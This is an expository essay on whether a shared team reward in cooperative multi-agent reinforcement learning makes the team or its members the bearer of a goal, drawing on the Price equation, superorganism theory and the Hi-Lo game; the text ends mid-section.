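# Does a Common Team Reward Make the Team, Rather Than Its Members, the Bearer of a Goal?

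## What a common team reward is and what it means to have a goal

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several learners improve by trial and error in the same environment. In its cooperative form, the training procedure gives every learner a common team reward, which is the same number for each learner and depends on how the whole group did. Engineers use this reward to train groups of robots, teams of players in video games and, more recently, groups of language models.

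When such training works, the group reliably does something useful, and people say that it has a goal. The goal might belong to the team as a unit or to each member separately, or the reward may not have determined any goal. Few authors ask which of these is true in quite these words, though biologists and philosophers of biology have long asked a similar question about cells and insects, whose ancestors lived alone and which now live as parts of bodies and colonies. Computer scientists mostly ask how to get the members to cooperate.

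### Reinforcement learning with one learner

A reinforcement learner repeatedly observes something about its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. For a warehouse robot, the observation might be a camera image, the actions might be turning, driving and lifting, and the reward might be 1 whenever a parcel reaches the loading dock and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose weights (its adjustable numbers) determine the rule.

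Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a parcel that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return.

REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, uses the return to change behaviour. The robot acts for a while, and the algorithm calculates the return G that followed each action. It then adjusts the weights by αγᵗG∇log π(a|h), where π(a|h) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after the history of observations h, t is the time step, and α sets the size of the adjustment. This makes each action the robot took more probable, in proportion to the return that followed it. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, actions followed by small returns become less probable relative to those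 followed by large ones.

The policy never takes the reward as an input. Amato stresses this in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explaining that the algorithm uses rewards to evaluate policies and that the learners can keep operating without rewards. A trained robot, for example, will keep driving in a warehouse where nobody counts parcels.

### Paying robots singly or together

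Now suppose the warehouse has two robots, A and B. In an hour A delivers six parcels and B delivers two, because a fallen box partly blocks B's aisle. If A stopped to move the box, A would deliver one fewer parcel and B would deliver three more.

| What A does | A's parcels | B's parcels | A's individual reward | A's common reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works only its own aisle | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
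| Stops to clear B's aisle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

When each robot is rewarded individually for its own parcels, training pushes A away from clearing the box. A common reward gives both robots the total, so training pushes A towards clearing it.

Some researchers use the average of the members' individual rewards instead of the total, as Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) do in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*. This would turn the 8 and 10 in the table into 4 and 5. For a team of fixed size, averaging changes the scale of the rewards but not the ranking of behaviours.

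They also describe a tiny world that isolates the effect. One place gives a reward r, but only after somebody has visited another place, which gives none. A learner on its own gets 0 for that first visit. A learner on a team of n gets at least r/n for it whenever a teammate is collecting r at that moment, so the common reward can teach a member to do the groundwork for a teammate's success. However, nobody can tell from a common reward of 8 that A delivered six of the parcels, so working out each member's contribution (credit assignment) becomes a separate problem.

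### What the members need not share

A common reward makes a team's members alike only in the reward they receive. Radke and colleagues define a team by this shared reward alone, and each member still observes its own surroundings and chooses its own actions.

The standard formal model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, makes the same separation. Its reward function R(s, a) takes the state of the world s and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and it carries no index for any particular member. The observations and the policies do carry one. Amato writes the joint policy as a product:

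π(a|h) = π₁(a₁|h₁) × π₂(a₂|h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ|hₙ)

Each factor depends only on that member's own history, so robot A can't act on something that only B's camera saw unless B does something that A can observe. This is still the usual set-up. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, starts from local observations, individual policies and one team reward. The paper also points out that A's environment keeps changing because B is learning too, a complication that a single learner never meets.

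The members need not share weights either. An algorithm may train a separate network for each robot or copy one network into both (parameter sharing). Even robots with the same network will act differently if they are in different aisles. A common reward also doesn't supply a plan. Radke and colleagues deliberately study teammates that have no means of communicating or coordinating.

How much central control there is, then, is a separate choice. Amato describes three arrangements:

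- A central controller sees every member's observations and issues every member's action, in training and afterwards.
- The algorithm uses everybody's information during training, but each member afterwards acts only on its own. This is the most common arrangement.
- Each member learns and acts separately from start to finish.

The same reward function can serve in all of them, but the range of possible behaviour differs enormously. Suppose each robot has two possible observations and two possible actions, and the task lasts three steps. If we count as Amato does, a robot may face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and the pair has 128² = 16,384. A controller with access to both cameras would face 21 joint histories with four joint actions in each, which makes 4²¹ policies, about 4.4 trillion. Separate control allows fewer policies but is harder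 to solve optimally, since its worst-case difficulty grows roughly doubly exponentially, compared with exponentially for the controller.

### How separate organisms became parts of one

In biology, separate units have sometimes combined into a larger one. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells merged into the complex cell that animals and plants are made of, single cells became animals, and solitary insects became colonies. Biologists call these events evolutionary transitions in individuality, or major transitions. In his survey *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the philosopher of science Okasha recommends defining them as the evolution of a higher-level biological unit out of formerly free-living ones. He takes this from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who observed in 1995 that entities which could replicate independently before a transition can afterwards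 replicate only as part of a larger whole.

The parts of a new whole can still have conflicting interests, because natural selection favours whatever raises fitness (roughly, an organism's success in leaving descendants), and a part may gain by exploiting the rest. Okasha lists kinship, policing and division of labour among the things that can align the parts' interests. When their fitness is aligned, what raises one member's reproductive success raises that of all. Insect colonies with sterile workers are an unusually clear example. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, such colonies evolved in obligately social insects only where the queen founded the colony after mating with a single male and never mated again. A worker is then as closely related to its siblings, averaged over brothers and sisters, as to its own offspring (0.5 in both cases), so raising equal numbers of brothers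 and sisters passes on as many of its genes as raising the same number of its own offspring.

The biologist David Queller separated fraternal transitions, in which related units join, from egalitarian ones, in which unrelated units join. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* classes animals and insect colonies as fraternal and the complex cell as egalitarian. If we apply the distinction to robots, copies of one network look like the fraternal case and separately built networks look like the egalitarian one, though Queller was not writing about machines.

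Biologists and philosophers also disagree about what happens to the parts. Okasha holds that the former organisms lose the status of organism and the new whole gains it. Wilmsen and Kost (2026) go further in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, stating that after a completed transition fitness is no longer a property of the lower-level units, because the transition has exported it to the whole. Others dispute that claim.

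In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) partly connect major transitions to multi-agent learning. They note that selection often favours cooperation among lower-level units because their success is tied to the collective's, and they treat cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning as one of several attempts to solve problems with collectives whose members' incentives agree. They mainly ask how such collectives keep generating new data to learn from, and they do not address what bears a goal.

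Reward can be compared to fitness, and the training algorithm to natural selection. On this comparison, giving every member the same reward aligns the members much as a shared reproductive fate aligns the cells of a body. If alignment helped to turn cells into one organism, perhaps it can turn learners into one agent. But fitness concerns the descendants that organisms leave, whether or not anybody measures them, whereas reward is a number that engineers choose. Natural selection also differs from REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy in place rather than replacing some variants with others.

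### What "the team has the goal" can mean

Suppose somebody says that robots A and B, as a team, have the goal of delivering parcels. That sentence has at least three readings.

Saying that a team has a goal may only describe how the team is scored. Someone counts the team's parcels and treats a high count as success. In this sense, two carts that follow painted lines and never learn anything also have the goal, as long as someone keeps count.

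It may instead be a claim about history. Training strengthened whatever raised the team's total, so A has the habit of clearing B's aisle because doing so raised the total in the past. Biologists explain a worker bee's sting in the same way, by what stinging did for earlier colonies. This kind of explanation accounts for where a behaviour came from, but it does not predict what the robots will do if the manager moves the loading dock.

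On the most demanding reading, a team has a goal only if it adapts its behavior to keep pursuing that goal when circumstances change. If the dock is moved, an aisle is blocked, or B is replaced with a slower robot, a team that pursues deliveries finds another way to keep the total up. A team that has only acquired habits does not adapt, and may, for example, keep driving to the dock's old location. Teams trained on a common reward may lack this flexibility, since Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues judge that existing approaches to aligned collectives, including cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, tend to be brittle in new situations.

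Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give this last reading a formal shape. They start with a single decision-maker. Let c be a context, meaning a setting of everything else in the model, including how the other decision-makers behave, and let F(c) be the policy that the decision-maker adopts in that context. With best-response rationality, the decision-maker counts as an agent with utility function U if, for every context c,

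F(c) ∈ argmaxₛ E[U | s, c]

where s ranges over the policies it could have adopted. The words "for every context" do most of the work, since doing well in one familiar warehouse isn't enough. Even so, the condition is too easy to meet, because anything at all maximizes a utility function that is constant. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two contexts.

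On their account, a group is a collective agent when we can successfully predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Their opening example is a common kind of learning system with two parts: a critic, which learns to predict reward accurately, and an actor, which learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part maximizes the reward itself, but under suitable conditions a simpler model, in which a single agent maximizes reward, correctly describes the pair.

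Whether something has a goal therefore depends partly on which model fits it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it models. A workable definition compatible with this conclusion is that the bearer of a goal is the thing whose behaviour is best explained and predicted by saying that it pursues the goal. That thing could be a robot or a pair of robots.

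A system can fit one of the three readings without fitting all of them. The painted-line carts have only a score. Robots that memorized one floor plan learned their behaviour from the team's total but may still fail when the plan changes. Conversely, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that people might see collective agency in a market, whose buyers and sellers share neither an objective nor a score. Each reading also applies to a single member, since a common reward scores and shapes robot A by the team's total, just as it does the pair.

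There are three competing positions on the most demanding reading. The first is that the team has the goal, because selection on the team's result can make a group behave like a single maximizer. Biology has a formal theory of this idea. The second is that the members have it, each as a separate optimizer whose objective matches the others'. The third is that a reward doesn't determine a goal at either level, because what a trained system pursues can differ from the reward it was trained on.

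## When selection makes a group act like a single maximizer

Biologists often predict an animal's behaviour by asking what an agent would do if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. This works even for animals that have no concept of descendants, because natural selection has kept the variants that left many. If biologists can predict a whole group's behaviour in the same way, then we have as much reason to attribute a goal to the group as to the animal. This is the best argument for the view that a common team reward makes the team the bearer of a goal. The argument depends on whether selection acts between groups or among the members within each group.

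### The Price equation

In 1970 the American scientist George Price found a way to write any change in a population's average as the sum of two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it as follows. Each parent i makes up a share qᵢ of the parent generation, and its offspring make up a share qᵢ′ of the next one. Its fitness is the ratio wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ, so a parent whose line doubles its share has a fitness of 2, and the average fitness is always 1. Let zᵢ be the parent's value for some trait and zᵢ + Δzᵢ the average value among its offspring. The average for the whole offspring generation is then Σqᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the parents' average, Σqᵢzᵢ, and rearranging gives

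Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Gardner calls the covariance Cov(w, z) selection. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. He calls the expectation E(wΔz) transmission, and it includes the effects of anything that makes offspring differ from their parents, such as mutation. The derivation uses only definitions, not biological assumptions, so the equation is true of any population, but we need to supply the fitnesses before we can use it to predict anything.

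In a population that lives in groups, the selection part splits again, by a rule that statisticians call the law of total covariance:

Cov(w, z) = Cov between groups (W, Z) + average over groups of Cov within each group (w, z)

Here W is a group's average fitness and Z its average trait value. The between-group covariance is positive when groups with more of the trait tend to be fitter. The within-group covariance measures the same relationship among members of one group, and it can easily have the opposite sign. For instance, an altruist helps its group do better than other groups but does worse than the selfish members of its own group.

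### Four learners in two teams

Suppose four learners work in two teams of two. Three contribute to their team's task and the fourth free-rides. After each round, every learner leaves copies in proportion to its reward. Each copy behaves exactly as its original did, so the transmission part is zero.

| Learner | Team | Contributes? | Own reward | Team's mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
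| 1 | A | yes | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | A | yes | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | B | yes | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | B | no | 7 | 5.5 |

Score contributing as 1 and free riding as 0. Team A averages 1 on that score and team B averages 0.5. A covariance is the mean of the products minus the product of the means, so the covariance between teams is

(6 × 1 + 5.5 × 0.5)/2 − 5.75 × 0.75 = +0.0625

The members of team A are all alike, so the covariance within it is 0. Within team B it is (4 × 1 + 7 × 0)/2 − 5.5 × 0.5 = −0.75. The average over the two teams is −0.375, and adding the between-team covariance gives a total of −0.3125. Because these are raw rewards and not shares, we divide by the mean reward, 5.75, which gives a change of about −0.054. Contributors therefore fall from 75% of the learners to about 69.6%, even though the team with more of them earned more. *The Price Equation Program* describes the within-group part another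 way, as change in the make-up of each group. Here, the share of contributors in team B falls from 1/2 to 4/11.

If every learner instead receives its team's mean reward, the team averages stay the same, so the covariance between teams is still +0.0625. Rewards within a team no longer differ, so the within-team part is zero and the total covariance is positive. The share of contributors rises to about 76.1%.

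Under the common reward, the free rider, learner 4, gets 5.5 instead of 7, but its contributing teammate also gets 5.5, so nothing inside team B favours either of them. Contributing spreads only because contributors are more often in the better team, where each member gets 6. If both teams had one contributor and one free rider, everybody would get 5.5 and neither behaviour would gain on the other. A member that does little can thus keep receiving the shared reward, which is how lazy agents arise.

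### Repression of competition

Biologists noticed long ago that equalizing success inside a group changes what selection favours. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) traces the idea to Egbert Leigh's work on meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm. An animal has two copies of each chromosome, and in a fair meiosis each copy has an equal chance of getting into any given egg or sperm. Since a chromosome can't increase its share at its partner's expense, it gains only when the whole animal has more offspring, which aligns the fitness of all the chromosomes. Frank considers repression of competition and kin selection (selection for helping relatives, who carry copies of the same genes) the two main forces behind the evolution of cooperation.

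In nature somebody usually has to do the repressing, and it costs them something. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, for example. Frank models a member that invests a in policing its neighbours and z in grabbing a larger share for itself, and gives its fitness as

w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The bars mark group averages, and c and d set how much vigour a member loses by policing and grabbing. The first factor is the member's remaining vigour, the second is its share of the group's resources, and the third is how well the group does. When policing is complete (ā = 1), every member's share is 1, however much anyone grabs.

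Policing can start to spread from nothing when r < 1 − c, where r is how closely a member is related to its group. Low relatedness helps because close relatives already restrain themselves and have less need for policing. Partial policing can increase grabbing, because members put in more effort to get around it. If grabbing costs nothing and r is 0.25, solving the model gives an equilibrium grabbing level of 0.75 without policing and 1.875 when ā is 0.8. The group still does better, since policing cancels most of the damage (the third factor rises from 0.25 to 0.625).

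A common team reward has only some of the effects of complete policing. It equalizes the members' shares, and because the engineers impose it, no member gives up anything to enforce it. But it doesn't cancel the damage a member does. A robot that blocks an aisle lowers the team's total and therefore every member's reward.

### Treating the group as an agent

With selection inside groups out of the way, does the group as a whole behave as if it were maximizing something? In 2009 Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, gave that question a mathematical form. They borrow the optimization program from economics, which consists of a strategy, the set of strategies available, and an objective function that gives each strategy a score. To describe a group as a maximizing agent, they make these identifications:

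- The agent is the group.
- Its strategy is the group's phenotype π, meaning the observable form and behaviour that its members' genes jointly produce.
- The available strategies are all the phenotypes that a group could have.
- The objective function is W(π), the reproductive success that a group with phenotype π can expect.

An optimal phenotype is one that no other phenotype beats on W. This definition only states what it would mean for a group to have reproduction as its aim. Gardner and Grafen note that they could have picked a different objective, and that a group may have an aim that it achieves badly. To justify the description, they have to connect it with what genes actually do, so they look for six logical links, or correspondences, between optimization and selection.

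| Correspondence | Clonal groups | Competition fully repressed | General case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I. If all groups are optimal, expected gene frequencies do not change | holds | holds | fails |
| II. If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant can spread | holds | holds | fails |
| III. If all groups are equally suboptimal, expected gene frequencies do not change | holds | holds | fails |
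| IV. If all groups are equally suboptimal, some rare new variant can spread | holds | fails | fails |
| V. If groups differ in success, each gene's expected change is its covariance with the groups' relative success | holds | holds | fails |
| VI. If expected gene frequencies do not change and no rare variant can spread, all groups are optimal | holds | fails | fails |

In clonal groups every member has the same genes, so there is no genetic variation within a group for selection to act on. The within-group part of the Price equation vanishes, leaving only Cov(W, Z). If all groups have the same W, this covariance is zero and selection changes nothing. But if they all have the same low value W° when a better phenotype with value W* is possible, some genotype can produce that phenotype, because one genotype determines the phenotype of a whole clonal group. If that genotype is introduced at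 a low frequency, its groups have W* while the rest have W°, so it spreads. Selection can therefore reach a stable equilibrium only when every group is optimal.

Under full repression of competition, groupmates may differ genetically but have the same expected reproductive success. Some may still be sterile workers, provided that each member had the same chance of reproducing beforehand. The within-group part of the Price equation vanishes here too, because expected reproductive success doesn't vary within the group and so its covariance with any trait is zero. But a better group phenotype may now need two different genotypes in the same group, and rare variants may never meet. For example, a team may need one robot to clear aisles and one to carry parcels. A lone clearer among robots that never carry adds nothing, so the population can remain in a stable state in which every team is worse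 than it could be. Correspondence IV therefore fails, and so does VI, because its proof relies on IV.

Gardner and Grafen find no justification for treating a group as a maximizer when its members differ both genetically and in expected success. Gardner (2017) shows in *The purpose of adaptation* why any selection within groups undermines that treatment. Without selection within groups, the gain in average group fitness caused by selection equals the genetic variance in group fitness. A variance can't be negative, so selection always pushes towards fitter groups. When members compete within groups, the equality no longer holds, and selection can push towards less fit groups. Gardner's example of a group that can be treated as a maximizer is the Portuguese man-of-war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of genetically identical animals.

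No real species has exactly zero selection within groups. Gardner and Grafen think it can still be useful to describe a group as a single maximizer where such selection is negligible, as in honeybee colonies, but that the description clearly isn't valid for most species. They also deny that sterile workers make a colony a superorganism, a group with adaptations of its own. A clonal group can be a superorganism without sterile members, and sterile workers can still be in conflict with the queen over the ratio of males to females.

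### Colonies with one queen

Their model left out the most familiar feature of an insect colony, the division between a queen who reproduces and workers who don't. Twyman and Gardner (2025) include it in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, where each colony has one queen and N workers. Only the queen's copies of a gene can be passed on, so the colony's genetic score in the Price equation is just hers. Selection within the colony is impossible because nobody inside it competes with her.

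Twyman and Gardner then ask whose genes determine what the colony does. If the queen's genes determine everything, all six correspondences hold. This is unsurprising, since the workers are then like an extension of the queen's body, and the result amounts to the older one for single organisms. They include this case to explore the logic, not as a realistic picture of a colony.

The correspondences also all hold when the workers' genes determine the colony's behaviour, and when the queen's and workers' genes both do. But selection can improve the workers' contribution only if relatedness between queen and workers is above zero, however low. Suppose workers build a better nest because of a gene that their queen doesn't carry and that is no more common in queens whose workers have it than in other queens. The colony thrives and the queen has more offspring, but they don't inherit the gene more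 often as a result. Its covariance with colony success is zero, and correspondence V correctly predicts that nothing changes. Twyman and Gardner say the correspondence holds trivially in this case.

This fits insect history, since many lineages that began with once-mated queens later evolved queens that mate with several males. On Twyman and Gardner's account, once only the queen can reproduce, the colony can remain a maximizer as relatedness falls, so long as relatedness doesn't reach zero.

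Gardner and Grafen introduced single mutant individuals, which had to meet before a better combination could form. Twyman and Gardner instead introduce whole variant groups, as might arrive by migration, so a better combination is present from the start. They suggest that the same change might restore the two correspondences that failed under repression of competition.

All six correspondences fail if workers lay their own eggs or if a colony has several reproducing queens, because selection then acts within the colony. Both situations are common among ants, bees and wasps, and biologists have described complete control by a single queen only in some stingless bees and some ants. The model also leaves out sex differences, which can cause conflict between queens and workers.

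### Common fate or the same fate by chance

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, accept the method and argue about which groups pass the test. The answer depends on whether "gene frequencies do not change" covers only genes that somebody in the population carries or every conceivable gene, including neutral ones that have yet to appear. Grafen's earlier work on single organisms used the wider meaning.

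On the wider meaning, the correspondences can fail even for clones. If two clonemates differ in fitness, perhaps because one gets more help, a neutral mutation that happened to be in the fitter one would spread even when all groups are optimal. Okasha and Paternotte prove that, on this meaning, correspondences I to V hold exactly when members of the same group have equal fitness. They think that IV is as defensible for repressed groups as for clones, because the theory of single organisms also requires the assumption that the right mutations occur together. A common reward that takes the place of fitness automatically meets the equal-fitness condition, whether or not the members are clones.

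On the narrower meaning, clonal groups do better. Okasha and Paternotte imagine groups of four, some AAAA, some BBBB and some AABB, where the mixed groups are the fittest and members of the same group have equal fitness. If the pure groups are equally common and have fitness 1, while the mixed groups have fitness 2, types A and B do equally well overall. Neither type spreads, so selection doesn't make the best kind of group more common. Correspondence V fails because groups differ in fitness, yet no gene that is present changes in frequency. This can't happen with clonal groups, since none of them is mixed.

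Their other objection is that members of a group can have equal fitness for different reasons. Some mechanism may tie their fitness together, or each may merely happen to be as fit as the next. Okasha and Paternotte describe this as the difference between sharing a common fate and having identical fates. The biologist George Williams, who criticized loose talk of group adaptation in the 1960s, similarly distinguished a fleet herd of deer from a herd of fleet deer. If speed evolved because it helped individual deer, the herd is fast, but speed didn't evolve because it helped herds.

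Contextual analysis, a regression method, can often tell them apart. It estimates how much an individual's fitness depends on its own trait p and how much on its group's average P:

w = β₁p + β₂P + remainder

For the four learners on individual rewards, reward = 5 − 3p + 4P fits exactly. A learner loses 3 by contributing if the team's average stays fixed, and each unit increase in the team average adds 4. On the common reward, the fit becomes reward = 5 + P, so a learner's own contribution matters only through the team. If every group is uniform, the method can't separate the two effects, and Okasha and Paternotte then ask whether members would still have equal fitness if one member's genes were different. Two deer herds, one all fast and one all slow, fail this test because a slow deer put among fast ones would still have a slow deer's fitness. Two identical robots that are each rewarded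 for their own parcels in identical aisles also fail, since their equal rewards are a coincidence. A common reward passes because all members still get the same reward when one of them changes.

Gardner replies that contextual analysis doesn't measure group selection in the traditional sense, because it still treats the individual as the thing selected and individual fitness as what selection acts on. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, contextual analysis has become the most widely used method in experiments and field studies of selection at several levels. This disagreement matters little for teams, since a common reward satisfies both sides. The covariance between trait and reward within a team is zero, and so is the effect of a member's own trait once the team's average is held fixed.

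### Whether the members stop being maximizers

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who have defended group selection for decades, think that Gardner and Grafen's standard for group adaptation is too strict. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011), they argued that a trait can be a group adaptation even if some selection goes on inside groups. They compare the outcome with the group optimum, which would evolve under group selection alone, and the individual optimum, which would evolve under individual selection alone. If altruism spreads to nearly everyone despite some pressure against it, the outcome is at the group optimum, and they call altruism a group adaptation. Suppose that, in the example of the four learners on individual rewards, team A's members earned 9.5 each instead of 6. The covariance between teams would then be +0.5, enough to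 outweigh the −0.375 within teams, and contributing would spread. If it reached nearly everyone, Sober and Wilson would call it a group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen would not, unless the selection inside teams were negligible.

Gardner and Grafen set a strict condition because they want a guarantee that selection is improving the group, and competition within groups removes that guarantee. Sober and Wilson can tell which level of selection prevailed only after seeing where the population ends up, and they admit that a population stuck near the middle is hard to classify. The strict condition is more useful for prediction, though it will exclude some groups that do serve a group interest.

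The two sides also disagree about policing. Gardner and Grafen hold that mechanisms such as policing can't be group adaptations, because the superorganism exists only after such mechanisms have ended the conflict. Sober and Wilson answer that group selection can act before a superorganism exists, and so can produce policing. Models support this possibility. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, find that selection among groups can favour individuals who reduce competition at a cost to themselves. Gardner and Grafen still have the example of honeybee workers, whose policing can be explained as favouring closer relatives over more distant ones. The dispute doesn't arise for a team trained on a common reward, because its engineers chose the reward before the team learned anything.

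Sober and Wilson's last objection bears on whether a goal belongs to the team rather than its members. Gardner and Grafen hold that individuals always maximize inclusive fitness, whatever the mix of selection within and between groups. Inclusive fitness counts the effects of an individual's behaviour on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. On this view, a clonal group maximizes group fitness while each member maximizes its inclusive fitness. Sober and Wilson object that this breaks a principle they take from Williams, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. If all selection was between groups, they say, nothing evolved as an individual adaptation.

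Gardner and Grafen already offer an answer. They separate what selection acts on, an individual's own reproduction, from what the resulting traits are for, inclusive fitness. On this view, clones keep their own objectives, which coincide. If that is right, the mathematics justifies calling the team a maximizer but gives no reason to stop calling its members maximizers too. The group replaces its members as the bearer of the goal only on Sober and Wilson's reading. Both readings predict the same gene frequencies, so population genetics can't decide between them. Whether members also transfer their fitness to the group is a separate dispute.

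### From colonies to trained teams

None of these biologists was writing about machine learning, so to apply their theory we have to decide what counts as a gene, an organism and a group. The obvious choice is to treat a network's weights as the genes, since they carry over from one round of training to the next. A team member then corresponds to an organism, a team to a group, and reward to reproductive success.

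The match is closest when engineers train by literal selection. Suppose an engineer runs a hundred two-robot teams and gives both robots in a team the same score. Gardner points out that any case of selection has a unit that varies, an arena in which the units compete, a character that changes, and a target that drives the change. If the engineer copies the best teams whole, the unit is the team, the arena is the hundred teams, the character is the pair's joint policy, and the target is the team's score. A good partnership between a clearer and a carrier then survives. If the engineer instead copies individual robots in proportion to their scores and shuffles them into new teams, the partnership breaks up every round, as the AABB groups do. The common reward is the same in both cases, so the reward alone doesn't determine whether selection preserves teams.

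Most training, including REINFORCE, copies nothing, and there may be only one team. The variation is among the actions the policy tries. We could treat an action's probability as its share of a population and the ratio of its new probability to its old one as its fitness. The Price equation would then hold exactly, as it does for any shares. But that fitness depends on the whole learning procedure, not just the reward. The procedure includes the size of the adjustment and the way changing the weights for one situation affects others, so a larger reward needn't mean a proportionally larger share.

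Parameter sharing, where all members run one network, is a fairly good counterpart to the clonal case. A change in the weights alters every member at once, so a single change can produce a better joint policy if the network can represent it. In a colony-like variant, training might update one member's network while its helpers run a different, frozen one. The helpers then resemble workers unrelated to their queen, because they affect the team's result but the reward never improves them.

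The biological condition "no selection within groups" is harder to apply to teams whose members have separate networks. Robot A's weights never replace robot B's, even when A earns more reward, so there is no selection within the team in Price's sense. The same is true when the robots are trained on individual rewards, yet A then learns to leave B's aisle blocked. So meeting the condition isn't enough to make such a team act like a single maximizer. The two networks are more like two species living together than members of one population, and the common reward changes the direction in which training pushes each of them.

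The proofs also make assumptions that may not hold in training. They assume that any better variant can appear, including the best one, but a gradient method takes small steps and can settle where no small step helps. A team that has stopped improving may therefore be far from optimal. Gardner and Grafen, like Twyman and Gardner, also assume that a group's success doesn't depend on what other groups do, apart from a scaling that affects all groups equally. That assumption fails when teams train by playing against each other.

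Gardner and Grafen kept their model simple by giving groups fixed phenotypes, though they note that flexible behaviour could be added. They establish that past selection shaped a group's traits as if for the sake of group fitness. Even if this carries over to a trained team, it leaves open whether the team would adapt when its circumstances change.

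## Why identical payoffs can still leave several separate agents

When every member of a team receives the same reward, no member can gain at another's expense, but the team may still not act like one agent. Each member controls only its own actions, and a choice that is best for each member, given what the others are doing, can be much worse than what they could achieve by changing together. This can happen even in a game with two players and two options each. That possibility is the main reason for thinking that the goal belongs to the members, each of which pursues its own objective, which matches the others'.

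### Two docks

Suppose robots A and B have to ship crates too heavy for one robot. If they meet at the north dock, they ship two crates an hour, and if they meet at the south dock, they ship one. If they go to different docks, they ship none. Neither robot can see where the other is heading, and each receives the team's total as its reward.

| | B goes north (Hi) | B goes south (Lo) |
| --- | --- | --- |
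| A goes north (Hi) | 2 | 0 |
| A goes south (Lo) | 0 | 1 |

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) traces this game to the economist Thomas Schelling and its name, Hi-Lo, to the economist Michael Bacharach.

If both robots are going north and A alone switches to the south, the total falls from 2 to 0. If both are going south and A alone switches to the north, the total falls from 1 to 0. A therefore has no reason to switch alone in either case, although two robots going south would get twice as much if they switched together. The same holds for B. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. One controller steering both robots would compare the four totals, 2, 0, 0 and 1, and send them both north.

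In a third equilibrium, each robot goes north with probability 1/3. Its partner then expects the same payoff from going north (2 × 1/3) as from going south (1 × 2/3), and the team averages only 2/3 of a crate. A therefore does better by going north only if it thinks B will go north with a probability above 1/3.

Standard game theory can't derive that two rational robots will both go north, even though both can see that it is better. A has a reason to go north only if it expects B to go north, and B is in the same position. One could suggest that A, knowing nothing about B, should give B's two options equal odds, which gives north an expected payoff of 1 and south 0.5. Gold and Colman reply that if this argument were sound, B could follow it too. A would then be certain that B was going north, which contradicts the equal odds that the argument started from. The game theorists John Harsanyi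 and Reinhard Selten added a rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everybody, but they considered it a stopgap, and Harsanyi later dropped it.

People have no such trouble. In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2006) report an experiment in which 54 of 56 students chose Hi when it paid ten times as much as Lo, and 54 did so when the ratio was only 10 to 9. Gold and Sugden accept that this is easy to explain if people are slightly irrational, for example if they start from equal odds, but they find it unsatisfactory to need such an assumption for so simple a game.

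### What sharing the reward does

Making the robots care more about each other wouldn't help, because a common reward already makes their payoffs identical. Suppose each robot gives weight λ to its own reward and 1 − λ to its partner's. When both rewards equal x, the weighted sum is λx + (1 − λ)x = x. As Gold and Colman point out, the payoffs of a Hi-Lo game therefore stay the same whether the players are selfish or altruistic.

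Sharing does matter in games where the members' interests conflict. Suppose each robot can either help the other or refuse, with these rewards:

| What the robots do | Individual rewards | Common reward (the average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both help | 4 each | 4 |
| One helps | 0 for the helper, 5 for the other | 2.5 |
| Neither helps | 3 each | 3 |

With individual rewards, each robot does better by refusing, whatever the other does (5 instead of 4, or 3 instead of 0), so both refuse and get 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the common reward, a robot does better by helping if its partner helps (4 instead of 2.5), but by refusing if its partner refuses (3 instead of 2.5). The common reward removes the conflict but leaves the robots with a problem like Hi-Lo.

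Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, takes this point from Bacharach and shows that it doesn't apply to every prisoner's dilemma. For example, if a lone helper received 2 instead of 0, the average with one helper would be 3.5. Helping would then be best whatever the other robot did, so the common reward would solve the problem. Identical payoffs therefore sometimes lead separate members to the team's best outcome without coordination, but they don't guarantee it.

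### Predicting a group with a model of one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues have a formal test that separates these cases. They count a group as a collective agent when treating it as one rational agent predicts what it does, both when somebody interferes with it and when nobody does.

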